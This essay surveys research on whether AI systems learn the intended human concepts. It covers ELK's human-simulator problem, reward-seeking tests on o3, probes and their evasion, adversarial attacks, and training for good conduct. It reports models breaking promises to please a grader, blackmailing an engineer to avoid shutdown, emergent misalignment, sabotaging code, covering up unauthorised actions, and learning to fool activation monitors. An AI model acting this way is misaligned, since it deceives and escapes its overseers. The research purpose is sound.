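Knowing something about the weights can also help. In another example, a person watches a hand press a button but can see the scene only from below. Her ratings are enough to determine her values if the AI knows that she doesn't care which way round the scene is, but not otherwise.

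People's ratings depend on their beliefs about an AI. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing how capable people thought the AI was changed which behaviour they preferred. Someone who wrongly expects an AI to act perfectly after training may prefer the start of a risky route that the AI won't be able to complete. Training on that preference can produce a worse AI.

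### Covering a person's concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person uses, let alone of her beliefs in every case. Lang and Forré therefore ask when an AI could use a different belief model from the person's own. One belief model *covers* another if, for any weights in the second, some weights in the first give the same value to every behaviour and the same rating to every observation. If a model is complete and covers the person's true one, any weights that fit her ratings will give the right values.

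A model covers the person's model if a single linear translation turns its features into hers, both for what happened and for what she believes happened. If nothing is known about the weights in advance, coverage always requires such a translation.

Suppose the hospital AI has no variable for pain or fear. Instead, it has these three:

- x = pain + fear
- y = pain − fear
- z = how fast the patient's body clears a drug

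Pain is (x + y)/2 and fear is (x − y)/2, so the AI can express the daughter's values as

−3 · pain − 1 · fear = −2x − y

For the second call, the AI's model of her beliefs also has to use x = 2 and y = 2, which correspond to pain without fear, rather than the true values, 5 and −1. If the AI does this for every call, its model covers hers.

Suppose the AI has only x and z. One patient has 2 units of pain and no fear, and another has 2 units of fear and no pain. Both clear the drug at the same speed. The daughter would give them values of −6 and −2, respectively. Coverage fails because x is 2 for both, so any weights on x and z give both patients the same value.

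Value learning can also fail when the AI has all the information. Suppose someone minds only when a patient is both in pain and afraid, and the AI calculates value as a weighted sum of separate on/off variables for pain and fear. Pain alone and fear alone should each have a value of 0, so both weights must be 0. But then pain and fear together also have a value of 0. The AI would need another variable for the combination, or a rule more complicated than a weighted sum.

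Coverage is a weaker requirement than a match between concepts. The AI can have extra variables, and no human concept has to correspond to a single one of its variables. A translation between the human concepts and the AI's variables must exist, but nobody has to find it, because the AI learns weights for its own variables directly from the ratings.

But extra variables can increase the ambiguity. In the first version of the example, the daughter has no beliefs about how fast her father's body clears a drug, so z is always 0 in the AI's model of her beliefs. Her ratings are then consistent with any weight on z, and the AI might change a patient's drugs just to speed up clearance. To rule this out, she could rate a report in which only z changed, and give it a 0. If an AI's behaviour can vary along 4,000 independent variables and nothing is known about their weights, the AI needs at least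 4,000 ratings to learn them.

### Using a language model as the belief model

Lang and Forré suggest using a very capable language model's activations as the features. Engineers would train a linear probe to predict people's ratings from activations that represent what those people believed, then apply the same probe to the activations the model produces when it sees everything that happened.

Activations that represent a person's beliefs are hard to get. If people misjudge behaviour only because they can't see all of it, engineers could show the model exactly what the people saw. If the model also has concepts that people lack, engineers could tell it to imitate a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. Telling a model to imitate a person may change its answers without changing its activations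 in the same way.

Lang and Forré did not test their theory. They expect a suitable translation to exist because researchers have used linear probes to find many human concepts in AI models. The moral directions that Yu and colleagues found in current models were much less precise than the theorem requires, although Lang and Forré have far more capable models in mind. The theorem applies only if the translation is exact for every behaviour and every observation, and they leave an approximate version to future work. Until someone proves one, engineers can't use the theory to work out how wrong an AI's values would be if the translation failed in 1% of cases.

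## Training that picks out a different concept from the one intended

Even if an AI has the right concept, training may select another. Suppose engineers train an AI on nurses' labels of hospital patients as "well" or "not well". The AI could learn to predict whether a patient is well or which label a nurse would give. These differ whenever a nurse makes a mistake.

*Alignment By Default* describes how such training could still turn out well. Any data collected about what people want is only a proxy for what they want. But a model that already has a simple representation of human values can score well by applying it to each case "as a proxy for our proxy", because the labels roughly follow those values.

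However, a model could score even better by learning how the labels come about. Suppose (with invented numbers) that nurses get 5% of labels wrong because they mistake quiet patients for healthy ones. A model that uses the concept of wellness and treats the errors as random needs an average of 0.286 extra bits per label to account for them. A model that learns the nurses' habit doesn't need those bits, but it needs, say, 100 bits to describe the habit. After 200 labels, the errors have taken only 57 bits, so wellness gives the shorter explanation, but after 1,000 labels they have taken 286 bits, and the nurses' judgement gives the shorter one.

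Wentworth's hope therefore depends on labels that are good enough to favour human values over cruder proxies, such as normal monitor readings, but not good enough to reveal how people produced them. He warned that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. He gave this route a 10–20% chance of working if a model did have a simple representation of human values. He thought developers might find a suitable objective by trial and error, but he worried most that this would favour systems that only appeared to work.

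### The vault and the diamond

ARC's report on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote in 2021, studies the same problem in a simpler setting. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its *predictor* takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence of actions whose predicted video they judge to be good.

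Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might end with a convincing fake in place of the diamond, and another with a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. Both videos look fine, but to predict them correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the fake or the screen. ARC therefore wants to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

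Engineers could train the reporter on cases that people fully understand, for example by letting a weak AI run the vault. At least two very different reporters would then get every answer right:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are in the vault.
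- The *human simulator* takes the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when a plan would fool people. In that case, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If engineers end up with the human simulator, the AI again has a reason to fake what the camera shows. And if people make predictable mistakes in the training data, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator, just as a model of the nurses does.

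### Training strategies and their counterexamples

ARC treats the search for a solution as a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that strategy could produce a reporter that gives clearly wrong answers. One plausible situation is enough to rule out a strategy, because ARC wants a method that works however the AI's mind develops. The method must also add little to the resources needed for training.

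One strategy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who doesn't think of that weakness will miss the trick, so a reporter that imitates the observer will get the answer wrong. But a reporter could imitate an ideal observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. That reporter would match the operator's labels perfectly, then fail when the AI exploited a fact about transistors that no person knew.

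Another strategy is to penalise complicated reporters, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator only has to map the predictor's variables to human ones. But that mapping may grow with the predictor, while the size of the human simulator depends only on the human model. The human simulator may therefore be simpler if the predictor is large enough and describes the world in terms of atoms or fields.

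In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. The winning proposals overcame every counterexample ARC had already published, but ARC found new counterexamples to them.

Several winners suggested training a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter for each. Engineers would penalise each reporter for differing from the previous one, rather than for its own complexity. For the simplest predictor, direct translation might well be the easiest way to answer questions. Each later reporter would then need only a small update to stay honest. ARC notes that many machine learning researchers have a similar hope that a system that is honest early in training will remain so.

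The counterexample is a predictor that develops a new way of predicting. For example, it might predict a grid of on/off cells by tracking each cell, then also begin to track moving patterns called gliders. As soon as the predictor gives gliders even a little weight, the direct translator needs a second set of translation rules. It may be simpler to add a human simulator for the glider part. The resulting reporter would translate some of the predictor's knowledge and answer as a person would about the rest, so it could pass many tests of honesty.

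### When the AI's basic concepts differ from ours

If people don't understand what the AI understands, AI assistants could try to explain it to them. But even if the assistants are honest and do their best, as ARC generously assumes, training a network to predict something may take much less computing power than training one to explain it. ARC compares a powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The explaining model might need far more computing power, and people would then have to choose between an AI they understood and a more capable one.

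ARC next considers searching directly for the changes to a person's world model that would most improve her predictions. These changes might add facts about transistors and leave her concepts of diamonds and robbers alone. In the worst case, though, the best model has no variables for diamonds or robbers. She could use it to predict the video perfectly and still not know whether the diamond was in the room.

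Matching such a model to everyday concepts might still be easier than discovering the model. ARC imagines aliens who simulate our universe and give us their code. Once people found which parts of the simulation corresponded to ordinary objects, the match might seem obvious. But ARC wanted a procedure for recognising the right match in any model, and did not have one.

An AI might model the world as atoms where humans think of solid objects, or predict society using principles that don't involve what individuals believe or want. ARC doubts that the mismatch will be as tidy as the first example, and worries most about messy differences that nobody could describe as higher-level or lower-level concepts. In 2021 it thought language models might mostly use human concepts, or might do some of their thinking in alien ways. It was unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining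 difficulty.

### A dictionary that makes the teacher right

A reporter could also go wrong without simulating anyone. One response to ARC's report treats the reporter as a dictionary that links words such as "diamond" to parts of the predictor. Training searches for a dictionary under which the teacher's answers are true. Many dictionaries may meet this condition, including one that links "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs.

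A rough calculation shows how easily a meaningless reporter could match its training answers by chance. Suppose a network has 10,000 on/off units that behave like independent coin tosses, and a reporter answers "yes" whenever two particular units are equal. There are about 50 million pairs of units, and each has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching 20 yes/no answers. Around 48 meaningless pairs will therefore match all 20, but with 40 answers there will almost certainly be none.

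More labels therefore rule out accidental matches, but they don't rule out a reporter that chooses its translation to fit each case. Such a reporter could work out what the teacher would say about a new case, then assign the predictor's variables meanings that make that answer true. It would technically be translating those variables, but its answers would be no more useful than the human simulator's. The problem is that the predictor can't correct a bad translation, whereas a person can correct you if you mistranslate their words.

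### If ontology identification were automatic

Another response from 2022 examines what would follow if someone solved the problem. It describes a hypothetical program that receives a suitable predictor and people's answers to a yes/no question in a set of easy cases. The program always returns a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

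You could then add the new cases to the easy set, train another predictor and run the program again. If you could keep finding suitable predictors, a modest ability to go beyond the labels in each round would be enough to eventually answer every case.

But some answers seem to depend on what people value. Suppose a robot surgeon rebuilds a dog as its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs work, but it can't live on any food on Earth, so it starves. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. To apply "healthy" and "diamond" correctly in these cases, a program would have to treat the same change differently, seemingly because of what people want from dogs and diamonds. The training data contained only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear where the program would get this information about values.

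One reader replied that the reporter could answer "ambiguous", and that the AI could avoid plans that got that answer. The response anticipates this and argues that a reporter needs to understand people's values to know when to stop. Another reader objected that the argument began with questions that have a definite answer in every case, then applied its conclusion to cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt.

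That objection seems right about the vault, where a stolen diamond is plainly gone. The puzzle is more serious for concepts such as wellness, which people would have to extend to situations they have never considered. The puzzle is not an impossibility proof. The response, which is presented as early-stage work, does not show that repeating the process would eventually cover every case.

### The impossibility theorem

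A proof of a different kind appeared in June 2026. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, represent the world as a causal network. Some of its variables are the AI's answers, and one is its training reward. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is *truthful* if Y really equals y. It is *honest* if y is the most probable value according to the AI's own model, given what it observes:

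P_AI(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_AI(Y = y′ | observations), for every other value y′

An honest AI can therefore be wrong. But Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, an AI with enough capability and information is honest exactly when it is truthful. It seems, then, that developers could get honesty by rewarding true answers.

Two further theorems explain why this can fail. Both concern *robustly capable* AIs, which earn the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration. An *evaluation simulator* is an AI that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe, a more general version of ARC's human simulator.

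- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI. This holds for any training strategy that is indifferent between AIs that are robustly capable on the training situations.

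For example, an engineer may correctly label every piece of code in the training set. The AI could learn to predict whether code is correct, or whether the engineer would call it correct. Both predictions would score equally well in training, but they would differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem about perfect feedback shows that training *may* go wrong, but not how likely this is. It also applies only if the training strategy doesn't favour either the honest AI or the simulator. Real training methods favour some solutions over others. Developers could try to exploit this, as ARC did with its penalties for complexity, or look inside the network. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, which is a weaker result than its title suggests.

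In another respect, Friedl and colleagues make the problem easier than it is. They assume that the AI's model has the same variables as the real environment, that the developers agree with the AI about what those variables are, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Ontology mismatch therefore adds a further difficulty. If an AI has no variable for wellness, the definition above does not determine which answer about wellness would be honest.

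### Models that side with the grader

Language models provide some evidence about which concept an AI learns from training. Developers often train them with a *grader*, an automated process that scores their answers. A model could learn to do what its developers want or to do what it believes the grader rewards, and both normally lead to the same behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing models' beliefs. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards some behaviour f while the company's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies then do f, the gap is

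Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The documents have to describe both parties' preferences because a model that read only about the grader's might assume everyone else shared them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

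| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap Δ is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version could evidently apply the concept of keeping a promise, since it kept 91% of its promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But its behaviour depended more on the concept of what the grader rewards than on the concept of keeping a promise.

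The same trend appeared with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, the models followed the grader's preference more often as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and company leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on two models that other researchers had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. The average difference between the two copies' rates rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The method mostly gave the right answer on models deliberately trained to please a particular party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

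The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The method also assumes that a model's concept of a grader matches the one in the documents. Højmark and colleagues think this is likely, because any capable model would benefit from representing whatever scores it, but they acknowledge that large amounts of reinforcement learning could produce concepts that documents describe poorly.

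Developers usually deal with a proxy by adding training cases in which it conflicts with the intended concept. That may not work when the proxy is predicting the grader's judgment, because the grader also assigns the reward in the added cases. A model that predicts the grader correctly will always score well.

### Whether weak labels bring out the right concept

More hopeful evidence comes from Burns and colleagues, who in 2023 trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. GPT-4 trained on GPT-2's labels did better than GPT-2 on a range of language tasks, whereas a model that only imitated GPT-2 would have repeated its mistakes. They called this result *weak-to-strong generalization* and suggested that the labels bring out concepts the strong model already has.

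Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that this can happen in a simplified network. They represent each prompt and answer as a list x of d numbers, and assume that the true reward is a sum over tasks:

r(x) = Σ r_k(θ_k · x), summed over all tasks k

Here θ_k is the direction in which x has to change to affect task k. Before the weak labels arrive, the strong model has narrowed each direction down to a space of only s dimensions. Finding the direction for one task then takes a number of examples that grows roughly as s^(3/2), which for s = 100 is 1,000, multiplied by constants and logarithmic factors. Without this narrowing, the number would grow at least in proportion to d, which might be 10,000.

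The proof therefore assumes that the strong model already has most of the concept and that the teacher has learned almost exactly the right direction. The strong model's error cannot fall below the teacher's. Awano and Suzuki do not consider a teacher with a consistent bias, like the nurses who overlook quiet patients. They note that Burns and colleagues had to stop training early to keep the strong model from overfitting to its teacher. This looks like Wentworth's window, where a model trained for too long learns how the labels were produced.

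Other methods try to avoid bad labels by training only on easy cases, as in ARC's starting proposal, or by using no labels at all. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether such methods could find the concept of truth in Llama 3.1 models. They gave a model two solutions to a maths problem, one right and one wrong, and told it that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The methods seem to have found whichever feature was most prominent in the model.

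In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. The answers from all but one group of methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false, and the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. A reporter that worked this way could not be relied on to answer "ambiguous". The study did not test weak-to-strong training, so Burns and colleagues' result may be less affected by these problems.

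Methods without labels cannot find a concept that nothing in the task points to. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The researchers told the model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than random guessing. The model could surely recognise the word "sun", but without labels or an explicit instruction, nothing indicated that this was the researchers' criterion.

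## Tying behaviour to a concept inside current models

Labels can lead a model to learn the wrong concept, so engineers have also tried working directly with the concepts a model already has. They have to find the right concept in the model's activations and then make the model's behaviour depend on it.

### Probes, features and steering

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far with lists of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word. Call one such list h. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results:

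p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns the total into a probability. Engineers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, such as descriptions of patients who are well or unwell. They can then run the probe on new text.

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild h from a large set of directions v₁, v₂ and so on, using only a few at a time:

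h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, where most of the f's are 0

Each direction is a *feature*, and its f measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages in which it is strong. The autoencoder may split one human concept among several features, so engineers might find features for "free of pain" and "able to walk" but none for "well".

*Steering* changes the activations while the model runs by replacing h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the concept that v represents, and a negative one weakens it. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a tool, since withdrawn, that let people do this with features from Llama 3 8B.

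Steering towards a concept is different from making it a goal. If engineers added the direction for "the patient is well" to a hospital AI's activations, it might act as if its patients were already well and stop giving them medicine. To turn the concept into a goal, engineers can have the model produce several answers, score each with a probe or feature for the concept, and use the score as reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

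### Reading single neurons

Looking at single neurons would be simpler than first training a probe or an autoencoder. Most researchers had given up on this approach because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own packs unrelated concepts into the same ones.

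Cammarata rejected this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined.

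Many neurons that look mixed started with a single function and expanded from it. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure is rough because it depends on how many weak activations you count and what you regard as one function.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two things with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

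That neuron is easy to understand, but it doesn't match any category that anyone would want to base a goal on. Neurons can also be too coarse. Cammarata found that one neuron in a smaller image network may respond to many kinds of car that a larger network distinguishes.

Another question is how many neurons engineers would have to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a larger Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Another model could use the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, so a description such as "medical distress" would pass this test without revealing whether the neuron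 responds to pain, fear or both.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in error. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each word or piece of a word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has so many more neurons that the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could check that many by hand, although AI agents might. inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

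Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If wellness is stored this way, engineers could recognise the related concepts but would still have to work out how they combine to represent it.

For now, labelled examples still help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons without labels and tested them as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

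### Rewarding a model with its own features

Prasad and colleagues reduced Gemma's hallucinations by using an internal concept as a reward. Probes scored Gemma's attempts to retract or correct its false claims, and the reward was that score multiplied by two ratings, one for readability and one for staying on topic. Because the ratings were multiplied, gibberish that scored well on the probes would receive little reward. Scoring 300 steps of training this way cost about $3,800 in computing. They estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the same text with web searches would have cost about $344,000.

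The probes could also find information in Gemma's activations that Gemma did not express when asked. Prasad and colleagues generated 256 possible responses to each false claim and picked the best response, once with the probes and once by asking Gemma to rate its own responses from 1 to 10. The probes' choices resolved the error nearly 15 percentage points more often.

Side effects were small. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. It lost two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and stayed within one point of its old score on nine other tests. When the system inserted corrections into an answer as Gemma wrote it, Gemma then made slightly fewer claims, and in rare cases repeated corrections made the text break down.

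The system caught only 56% of false claims, and it handled 42% of those it caught badly. The probes had learned to reproduce Gemini's judgments, and Gemini also gave the final scores, so any mistake Gemini makes consistently could count as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

Hallucination is also a convenient concept to start with, because someone can look up whether a claim is true. Engineers who trained a probe for wellness would have no such check when people disagree about what wellness means.

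### When a system searches for high scores

Gemma was trained for only 360 steps, which left little time to find weaknesses in its reward. A more intensive search can find weaknesses like those in image classifiers, where tiny changes to a picture of an apple can make the classifier label it a toaster.

A simple calculation shows how small changes can add up. Suppose a classifier's score for "toaster" is the sum of wᵢxᵢ over the 3,072 colour values in a tiny photograph, where each value lies between 0 and 1 and each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. Now change every value by 8/255, or about 3%, in whichever direction raises the score. The score rises by

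3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 ≈ 4.8

If a sigmoid turns the score into a probability, as in a probe, a deliberately chosen change can raise the probability of "toaster" from 8% to 92%. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by less than 0.1. A test with random noise would therefore make the classifier's concept look fine.

An AI that searches for high reward is in the same position as someone trying to fool the classifier, even if it doesn't intend to. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, attribute classifiers' vulnerability to being fooled to a subtle mismatch between how people classify images and what networks learn from fixed, labelled images. People see an object from many distances and angles, and their eyes are always moving slightly.

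Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave a network four versions of each image together, with resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, and added random noise and small shifts. They also combined the guesses from several of its layers, using a rule that stops any one overconfident layer from deciding the answer. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, without training the networks on attacked images. Under a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255, their best combinations of these networks correctly classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 images and 48% of CIFAR-100 images.

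The changes that still fooled the networks often looked meaningful. In one example from *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, the attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and leaving the white parts as snow. In another, it turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. The post concludes that networks can learn visual concepts much closer to ours if their answers have to hold at several scales.

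But these networks were much easier to fool than they had seemed. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained networks with the published code and attacked them more carefully:

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 88.9% right | 64.1% right |
| Standard attacks | 61.8% right | 47.9% right |
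| Attacks designed for this method | 10.9% right | 13.6% right |

The standard attacks change an image step by step in whichever direction most increases the error. In these networks, the random noise and the rule for combining layers made that direction change erratically, so the attacks failed. Zhang and colleagues replaced the rule with a simple mean and averaged over many random versions of each image. They found changes that fooled this simpler network and usually fooled the original one too.

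Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a network will be hard to fool if the changes that fool it usually look meaningful to people. Zhang and colleagues found evidence against this, and point to an earlier defence that failed in the same way. Training at several resolutions may well bring a network's concepts closer to ours, but a very small search can still find where they differ. Likewise, if an AI's hospital plans look sensible to doctors, that is weak evidence that its concept of wellness is right.

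Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that when they changed a picture of a dog so that an ordinary network labelled it a car, most of the network's earlier layers still represented it as a dog. Attaching the reward to one of those layers instead of the final output would only give an optimiser a new target, because when they aimed an attack at a particular layer, that layer's accuracy fell to zero as well.

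Training can also raise a language model's score on a probe by changing the activations that the probe reads. Moving h in the direction of w raises p whatever the model writes. A model trained to satisfy a probe on its own activations may learn the behaviour engineers want, or it may only learn to represent bad behaviour in a way that the probe does not detect. In the second case, the probe also stops working as a monitor.

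Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which read the trained model's text. The trained model could then influence its reward only through that text. After training, the probes worked just as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, though Prasad and colleagues accept that this might change with more optimisation.

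Unusual text can still make a frozen probe give a wrong score. For example, Tigges and colleagues' agents used their descriptions of neurons to write passages that activated those neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Nobody knows whether a probe's score means the same thing on text this unusual.

Losing a reliable monitor is also becoming a more serious problem. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As developers learn less from what a model writes, they depend more on detectors that read its activations.

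### Whether training can reach a general concept of good conduct

Most developers train a model on examples of good behaviour rather than attaching rewards to its internal concepts. They hope the model comes to rely on a broad concept of good conduct, which would guide it in situations the examples don't cover.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens. Earlier research had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in various ways and measured how often they still behaved like this.

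*Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the study, reports that training on good responses to similar dilemmas reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, or to 3% when the responses also included ethical reasoning. In another set of training data, users faced the ethical problems and the AI advised them. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test.

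Training on examples similar to the test also failed to improve the models' behaviour in separate audits. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about AIs that behave well did help. Models that started out better behaved than the others remained so during later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training models to give advice also improved their decisions about whether to blackmail an engineer, though the two tasks have little in common on the surface. This suggests that the models already had a concept of good conduct that applies to both, and that training made them use it more when they acted. However, the training may instead have taught the models to stop and think about ethics before acting, which would give any moral concept more influence. Better behaviour also does not show which concept a model is using, because "what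 is right" and "what Anthropic would approve of" lead to the same choice in nearly all of these cases.

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, is evidence that models have a general concept of *bad* conduct. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the AI did not mention to the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, for example saying that AIs should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code for a security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and the AI's deception of the user seems to have mattered.

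Researchers at OpenAI later used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause of emergent misalignment and found a feature that normally activates strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model give harmful answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after retraining, including in some models that became emergently misaligned. They concluded that retraining reuses functions the neurons already had.

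Researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed too, so this is stronger evidence than Kutasov and colleagues' that the model has a general concept and that its behaviour can come to depend on it. But the concept may be closer to "the sort of thing a villain would say" than to "what harms people". An AI that avoided sounding like a villain could still harm a patient by keeping them permanently sedated, if it did so gently and with good intentions.

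Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic about training for good conduct, and wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

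*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures in leading models working as agents. The models sabotaged code, helped with fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. A model that coaches a whistleblower could be acting on a concept of good conduct that its developers don't fully share, rather than lacking moral concepts.

Lindsey's statement is compatible with models having a broad concept of good conduct. If training linked that concept to behaviour only in conversations, a model might apply it when giving advice but not halfway through a long programming task. Or the model might have several narrower concepts, such as "a good adviser" and "a good programmer", that agree in training but differ elsewhere. Engineers could address the first problem by linking the broad concept to behaviour in more situations, but they would need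 a different remedy for the second because the model would have no broad concept to link.

Training can generalise well when the target is clearly defined. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents take ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, one at a time and devise training methods against each. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained for, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

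Each of these failures already had public tests, so the agents could measure whether a method worked. No such test exists for whether a model has the right concept of a patient's well-being. Chen and colleagues' results also concern one failure at a time, and a model that has learned not to deceive or flatter people may still have the wrong idea of what is good for them.

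## What can be done when the concept is missing or different

An AI may lack the human concept that its goal refers to, use a different one, store it only in scattered pieces, or have one that passes every test but fails when the AI searches more widely. Two remedies already discussed are allowing only hypotheses that designers can read and inferring a person's concepts together with her preferences. Other methods change the AI's concepts, teach them to people, or try to work even when the concepts don't match.

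### Training on people's similarity judgements

Making a model larger does not reliably make its concepts more human. According to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), larger image classifiers were more accurate, but their similarity judgments were not consistently closer to people's.

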